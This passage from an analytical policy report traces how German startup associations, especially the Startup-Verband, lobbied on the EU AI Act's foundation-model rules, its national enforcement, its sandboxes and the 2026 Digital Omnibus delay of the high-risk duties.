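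In its statement of 30 November, the KI Bundesverband (2023) took a middle position. It sided with the three governments against tiers and computing thresholds, but it also wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, including documentation for the companies that build on their models. It pointed out that those companies were in the majority and often small. It also argued, as the startup coalitions had not, that without documentation customers will prefer developers rich enough to promise to cover the customers' legal costs, which favours the largest American companies over Aleph Alpha.

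Two associations whose members mostly use AI went further. In October, the BVMW, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, and the BVDW, which represents the digital economy, called for an agreement on model rules before the 2024 European elections. They saw having no model rules as a greater danger to small businesses than having them. According to Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023), they warned that pushing responsibility onto companies further down the chain would overwhelm many of them.

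Europe had only a handful of serious model developers, and the startups that most needed the information were those with high-risk products, a small minority of generative AI startups in the appliedAI Institute's later count. The final Act gives that minority much of what it needed. Under Article 53, developers must prepare and maintain up-to-date information for companies that want to build a model into their own systems. In a June presentation, Sohn (2024) of Aleph Alpha suggested supplying it through a model card, a service description and the contract. A company selling to businesses would largely need these documents anyway.

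### The critics and the lobbyists' reply

Bareis argued that the three governments' plan would move all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of users, public agencies and smaller firms. In his view, large technology companies were using familiar stories about innovation and foreign competition to escape regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had swayed the outcome and that American companies had benefited. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, the group again raised the suspicion that Mistral had done Microsoft's "dirty work".

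Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry. In its letter, DigitalEurope appealed for "new innovative players" born in Europe, but its members included Apple and Google, according to Reuters' *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models*. A reader could easily have taken the letter for a plea by startups.

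The claim that Mistral acted for Microsoft is much weaker. Microsoft invested in Mistral after the negotiations, and Corporate Europe Observatory finds the timing suspicious but gives no evidence that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. The American companies also disagreed with each other. Google wanted negotiators to reject the upper tier, while Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable models, which would have spared Mistral. Bareis also counts Mistral and Aleph Alpha as "BigTech", though Mistral had only 22 employees.

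Neither Bareis nor Corporate Europe Observatory names the Startup-Verband in these accounts, and the criticism is connected to the association only through Miele's signature on the open letter. The Observatory discusses the letter but names only its three initiators: Cédric O, a former French minister and adviser to Mistral; René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg.

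The lobbyists replied that regulation helps big technology companies. Jörg Bienert, president of the KI Bundesverband, wrote in the July paper that these companies can cope with any rules and will even ask for more, because rules keep smaller competitors out. This is a reasonable objection to Parliament's text, which gave a startup and Google the same duties, but not to the two-tier plan, which put the expensive duties on the largest developers. Papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory also suggest that Google, Microsoft and Meta were asking member states for fewer duties in 2023.

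Both European developers were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said it was fine.

### The model rules since August 2025

The model rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Aleph Alpha planned to sign only the chapters on transparency and copyright, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The company left out the chapter on systemic risk because it had stopped developing frontier models and now adapted other companies' models for business customers.

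There has been little time to test the rules. The Act lets the Commission fine model developers only from August 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Startups were especially concerned with whether a company that retrains someone else's model legally becomes its developer. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, which the Startup-Verband did not sign, demanded clarity on this. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that means retraining on more than 5 trillion tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

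In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, as it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. In the same month Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with the Canadian company Cohere. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Soltys's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). Aleph Alpha still develops its own models, and in October it released Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry, as dpa-AFX reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

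Cédric O warned in 2023 that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Mistral's growth doesn't refute him, because he was attacking Parliament's draft and the final rules are milder. Aleph Alpha's retreat isn't good evidence for his warning either. The company gave up frontier models before the rules applied. Its founder called the text fine after the deal, and in 2025 the news site Sifted quoted him as seeing "plenty of small things" to improve but no threat to European models. A shortage of money is a likelier explanation for the retreat. Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding package was worth $500 million, a fraction of what Mistral raised in a single round three years later.

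## What the association has asked for since the Act was passed

After the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, German startups still didn't know who would enforce it or how. The economics ministry invited interested groups to a two-hour discussion on 25 March, according to written comments by the KI Bundesverband (2024). The Startup-Verband's Lobbyregister entry lists a three-page statement sent to the ministry the same day, presumably for that meeting. The association argued its case in public before the Bundestag's digital committee seven weeks later.

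### Büttner's evidence to the Bundestag

On 15 May 2024 the committee questioned eight experts and a Commission official about the choices that the Act leaves to Germany. Nicole Büttner, speaking for the Startup-Verband, welcomed in principle that Europe now had a comprehensive legal framework, according to the Bundestag's transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). She compared startups to players on a pitch, who need a referee. She worried that Germany would apply the rules in a way that put its own companies at a disadvantage.

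She asked first for as little national legislation as possible. Most founders want to sell across Europe from the start, and different rules or interpretations in each country would slow them down. Kilian Groß, the Commission official, explained that Germany could add stricter rules only where the Act expressly allows them, chiefly on biometric identification and AI at work. It could restrict how people use an AI system but could not set extra conditions for selling one. This left little risk of 27 different product laws, but countries could still interpret the Act differently, a larger risk that Büttner also named.

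She next demanded a single point of contact. If one authority checks a product for data protection, another assesses its risks and a third supervises the market, any disagreement between them requires a further procedure, and the startup has to wait. She said this had already gone wrong in data protection. As an example, Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband said founders had told him that dealings with the data protection authorities were much more intensive in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich.

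Büttner would not say which authority should take the lead. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, an FDP member, named four candidates: the competition authority, the IT security office, the federal data protection commissioner and the Bundesnetzagentur. She replied that the committee could judge their expertise better than she could. She said that whichever authority it chose would need qualified staff early, and recalled that officials were overwhelmed when companies first applied for approval of digital health apps.

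Büttner proposed two teams within one body, one to advise companies and one to inspect them. She reasoned that a startup that wants help has to show officials the weak points of its product, and it won't do so if the same officials are looking for violations. She said this arrangement worked well in Britain. She also wanted the advisers to have targets that reward them for making innovation possible. The separation would reassure founders only if the advisers were allowed to withhold from the inspectors what they learned, and Büttner didn't say whether they should be.

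She wanted authorities to admit whole companies to the sandboxes. Young companies often change their product, data or customers, and a startup that needs new approval for each use would lose much of the time the sandbox was supposed to save. She did not want a startup's first five employees all to be working on compliance.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI, pointed out that a sandbox does not lower the Act's requirements. The authority can choose not to impose fines, but the company still has to comply in the end. Büttner's "fast lane" would save a startup time and reduce its legal risk, but the startup would still have all the same duties.

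In its written evidence, the association suggested independent oversight of AI used by the military and the intelligence services, which the Act exempts. Asked about this, Büttner said that parliament or a special authority could provide the oversight.

### What consumer groups and unions wanted

Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv also wanted a single point of contact, but for people with complaints. A consumer who believes credit-scoring software has rated her unfairly should not have to find out which authority is responsible, and the authority that takes the complaint should stay in charge of it until the end. Ehrig also asked for consumer representatives to take part in investigations and for an independent advisory board with the right to request information about particular systems.

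At the hearing, Büttner declined to say on the startup association's behalf which authority should take the lead. The consumer federation's representative considered the Bundesnetzagentur a logical choice because it already coordinated the supervision of online platforms.

The main conflict was over what Germany should add to the EU rules. Ehrig wanted Germany to ban private companies from using remote biometric identification in public spaces. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, wanted a ban with no exceptions, even for the police. He also wanted a public register of all AI used by government bodies, since the EU database would cover only high-risk systems. The register would affect few startups other than those selling to the state, but a ban would close off a market for some.

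Oliver Suchy of the trade union federation DGB made the proposal that would affect startups most directly. He wanted a law requiring employers to assess how an AI system would affect their staff, and to involve employee representatives before introducing it. In his experience, companies usually consulted the representatives only after making the decision.

The duty would fall on the employer, but it would slow sales for startups that sell hiring software. Suchy replied that staff who distrust a system won't use it well, so early consultation helps the technology spread. He cited companies that already consulted staff early, though large firms with established works councils may find this easier than a startup's smaller customers.

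### Vouchers and standards in the 2025 declaration

In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, the Startup-Verband, France Digitale and the European Startup Network published their joint *Political Declaration for the AI Action Summit*. The declaration doesn't mention the AI Act by name. The three groups wrote that Europe should combine "robust enforcement of existing rules" with an environment that encourages innovation. Most of their proposals concerned capital, public contracts, computing infrastructure and the power of large technology companies.

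The declaration did take up one of Büttner's proposals from the hearing, AI vouchers for small and medium-sized firms. The state would pay part of the cost when such a firm first introduces AI, for instance by working with a startup, and would also support staff training. Büttner had argued that German companies invest only about half as much in AI as American ones, and noted that the government's own 2022 startup strategy proposed vouchers.

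The KI Bundesverband also argued for vouchers. In its *Konzeptvorschlag KI-Voucher* (2025), it said they would make it cheaper for small firms to start using AI and give young AI companies access to customers. Vouchers don't lower compliance costs, but a startup with more revenue can more easily afford those costs. The weakness is that some firms would use the money for projects they had already planned. The three associations behind the declaration gave neither a budget nor an estimate of how many additional projects vouchers would produce.

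They also asked the EU to speed up technical standards and make them suitable for small firms. The standards matter because the Act describes many duties in general terms. For example, a provider of high-risk AI must use data of suitable quality, but the Act doesn't specify which tests are enough. European standards bodies translate such duties into technical requirements, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Without them, a startup has to work out its own solution and hope the authority agrees. Kilian had told the Bundestag committee that companies would need the standards by summer or autumn 2025 to have enough time to prepare.

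### The association's view of the German draft law

The Act gave member states until August 2025 to name their authorities, and Germany missed the deadline. The new digital ministry was still consulting on a draft law that autumn. The Startup-Verband replied on 10 October with its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), which was largely positive about the draft.

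The association now backed the Bundesnetzagentur as the central supervisor and accepted that specialist authorities should keep sensitive fields such as finance, because they had expertise that a new body could not build up quickly. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when Büttner wanted supervision to be as central as possible and warned against dividing it among several authorities. But her examples had concerned overlapping checks on the same product, and she had not argued for taking banks' AI away from BaFin, the financial regulator. This position was close to what Kilian had recommended at the hearing. He had pointed out that BaFin already required banks to test their credit risk models.

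The association attached two conditions. First, specialist authorities should help companies comply as well as inspect them. Second, all the authorities should use a planned coordination centre to agree on common, binding interpretations and publish them. Otherwise a startup could follow the Bundesnetzagentur's reading of the law and then learn that another authority disagreed.

Making such interpretations binding may be difficult in Germany because some of the product authorities belong to the federal states. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law, told the committee in 2024 that the constitution does not allow a central federal AI body to run supervision jointly with state authorities. The association didn't explain how its proposal would avoid this problem.

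It also supported the planned help desk at the Bundesnetzagentur, where startups without a legal department could get information, advice and training material. The association hoped that official guidance would also reassure these startups' investors and customers. It did not ask that companies be able to rely on the help desk's answers if an inspector later disagreed, although that protection would matter a great deal to a founder.

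The association's most ambitious request was for the sandbox to offer binding conformity checks, so that a startup could leave with an official decision that its system meets the requirements. Under the Act, a company that finishes a sandbox project receives a report on what it did and learned. Inspectors must take the report into account favourably, but it doesn't certify the product. Binding checks would give founders a much stronger reason to take part.

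A startup that provides hiring software normally assesses it alone, so an official check would replace its own judgement with the authority's. If a medical device needs an outside inspection, the check could help only if the inspector accepted the result, and German law can't simply override the EU's inspection procedure.

Binding checks are also hard to reconcile with Büttner's evidence. She had wanted founders to speak openly to advisers who were not inspecting them, but a binding check brings an inspector into the sandbox. Both could work if the startup worked with the advisers first and then applied to the inspectors, but the association didn't propose this.

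The KI Bundesverband was more specific than the Startup-Verband about what small firms needed. Its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) asked for sandbox access with deadlines and clear admission criteria, and for standard templates that authorities would accept as proof of compliance. The Startup-Verband had asked for "fast" procedures without proposing a deadline.

### The dispute with the data protection authorities

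The ministry's draft angered the data protection authorities of the federal states by assigning supervision of certain high-risk systems to a new independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur. The authorities argued that the Act had already given them this role. Meike Kamp, Berlin's commissioner, spoke of a massive weakening of fundamental rights. Speaking for the Startup-Verband, Verena Pausder defended the draft in heise's *AI regulation*. She said Germany needed strong central supervision and called it "small-minded" that 17 data protection authorities were discussing an unnecessarily complicated solution.

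The dispute mainly concerned AI for the police and the courts, which few startups sell. Pausder's general complaint about divided responsibility is more convincing for companies that process personal data, but giving the Bundesnetzagentur more power doesn't solve their problem, because European data protection law still applies and its supervisors keep their role. In a statement on the later bill, the federal commissioner, BfDI (2026), pointed to European case law that obliges other authorities to coordinate with data protection supervisors when a case involves data protection. The KI Bundesverband complained that the German law left the relationship between the two sets of rules unclear, so a startup could face two inspections of the same system. Büttner had warned about this in 2024.

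### The German bill

The cabinet sent its bill to parliament as Bundestag paper 21/4594, and the digital committee held a hearing on it on 23 March 2026. Kilian, again from the KI Bundesverband's board, was one of the experts. *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026) covers the division of responsibilities and deemed approval, under which an application counts as granted if the authority doesn't answer in time.

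Parliament can change a bill after a hearing, so the comparison below is with the government's plans and not with a final law.

| Startup-Verband's demand | Government's plans |
| --- | --- |
| Few national additions | Mainly responsibilities, procedures and support for companies |
| One lead authority | Bundesnetzagentur in the lead, with BaFin and product authorities keeping their fields |
| Binding common interpretations | Coordination centre, but no binding mechanism according to BVDW |
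| Help desk | Included |
| Binding checks in the sandbox | Sandbox included; no binding checks in the ministry's draft |
| AI vouchers | A budget question outside the bill's subject |

The digital economy association BVDW also complained mainly about the lack of a binding mechanism. In its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), it welcomed the sandboxes and advice but warned that federal, state and specialist authorities could still apply the law differently.

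The government's plans match much of what the Startup-Verband wanted, but that is poor evidence of its influence. According to heise, the previous government had already intended to give most of the supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur. The KI Bundesverband had suggested the same authority as early as 2024. The Act requires every member state to provide a sandbox and to support small firms. The Startup-Verband's request for binding checks was more distinctive, but it had less success with that request.

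A separate bill, Bundestag paper 21/218, is meant to make it easier to test innovations in sandboxes generally. Lajla Fetic, who had also spoken at the 2024 hearing, gave evidence on it for the appliedAI Institute for Europe on 20 May 2026 (Fetic 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland*).

### The debate on delay and the Digital Omnibus

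The standards that Kilian had wanted by autumn 2025 did not arrive in time. On 10 October 2025, the day the Startup-Verband sent its statement to the digital ministry, Caroline Stage Olsen, the digital minister of Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, defended a pause for the high-risk rules. She argued that companies lacked the right standards and guidelines, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" (Agence Europe, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

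Startups disagreed about whether to delay the Act. In June 2025 dozens of founders and investors, including the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable, asked the EU to pause it, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). France Digitale, the Startup-Verband's partner in the February declaration, had objected a month earlier to reopening the law. France Digitale's public affairs director, Marianne Tordeux-Bitker, said in an article republished by BeBeez that businesses had been adapting to the rules for more than a year and that changing them at that point would create "total uncertainty".

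Both sides had a reasonable argument. A delay gives more time to startups that have not begun to prepare, but it also reduces the lead of those that have already paid for compliance. Late standards strengthen the case for a pause, though, because even well-prepared companies can't follow standards that have not been finished.

The Startup-Verband's own position on a pause is unclear. It did not ask for one in the February declaration or in its October statement, though the October statement was about German law and so was not an obvious place to ask. When Pausder attacked the data protection authorities, she mentioned the EU talks on simplifying the Act but did not say which changes she wanted. The association's review of the government in April 2026, a few weeks before the Omnibus deal, did not mention the Omnibus.

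In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and set latest possible start dates. The BVDW liked the link to standards but objected that the complicated mechanism made planning difficult. A company might not know until fairly late when its duties would begin. The proposal also covered staff training, the transition period for generative AI and the powers of the Commission's AI Office.

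The negotiators were under time pressure. Without a deal, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, as the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Moratorium für den AI Act in greifbarer Nähe* (2026) warned on 6 May. Parliament and Council reached an agreement that month and set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
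| Stand-alone, such as hiring or credit-scoring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay gives a startup more time to raise money and wait for standards. The duties remain, so the delay lowers the eventual cost only if following the standards turns out to be cheaper than the startup developing its own solution.

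The objection to delay is that consumers face the risks even before the standards are ready. Ehrig had told the committee in 2024 that people already encountered AI in credit scoring, and that the Act was supposed to give them reason to trust it. Under the new dates, a company that sells credit-scoring software has 16 more months before the Act requires it to check its training data for bias. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant may find it hard to prove discrimination if the provider has not yet had to document how its system works.
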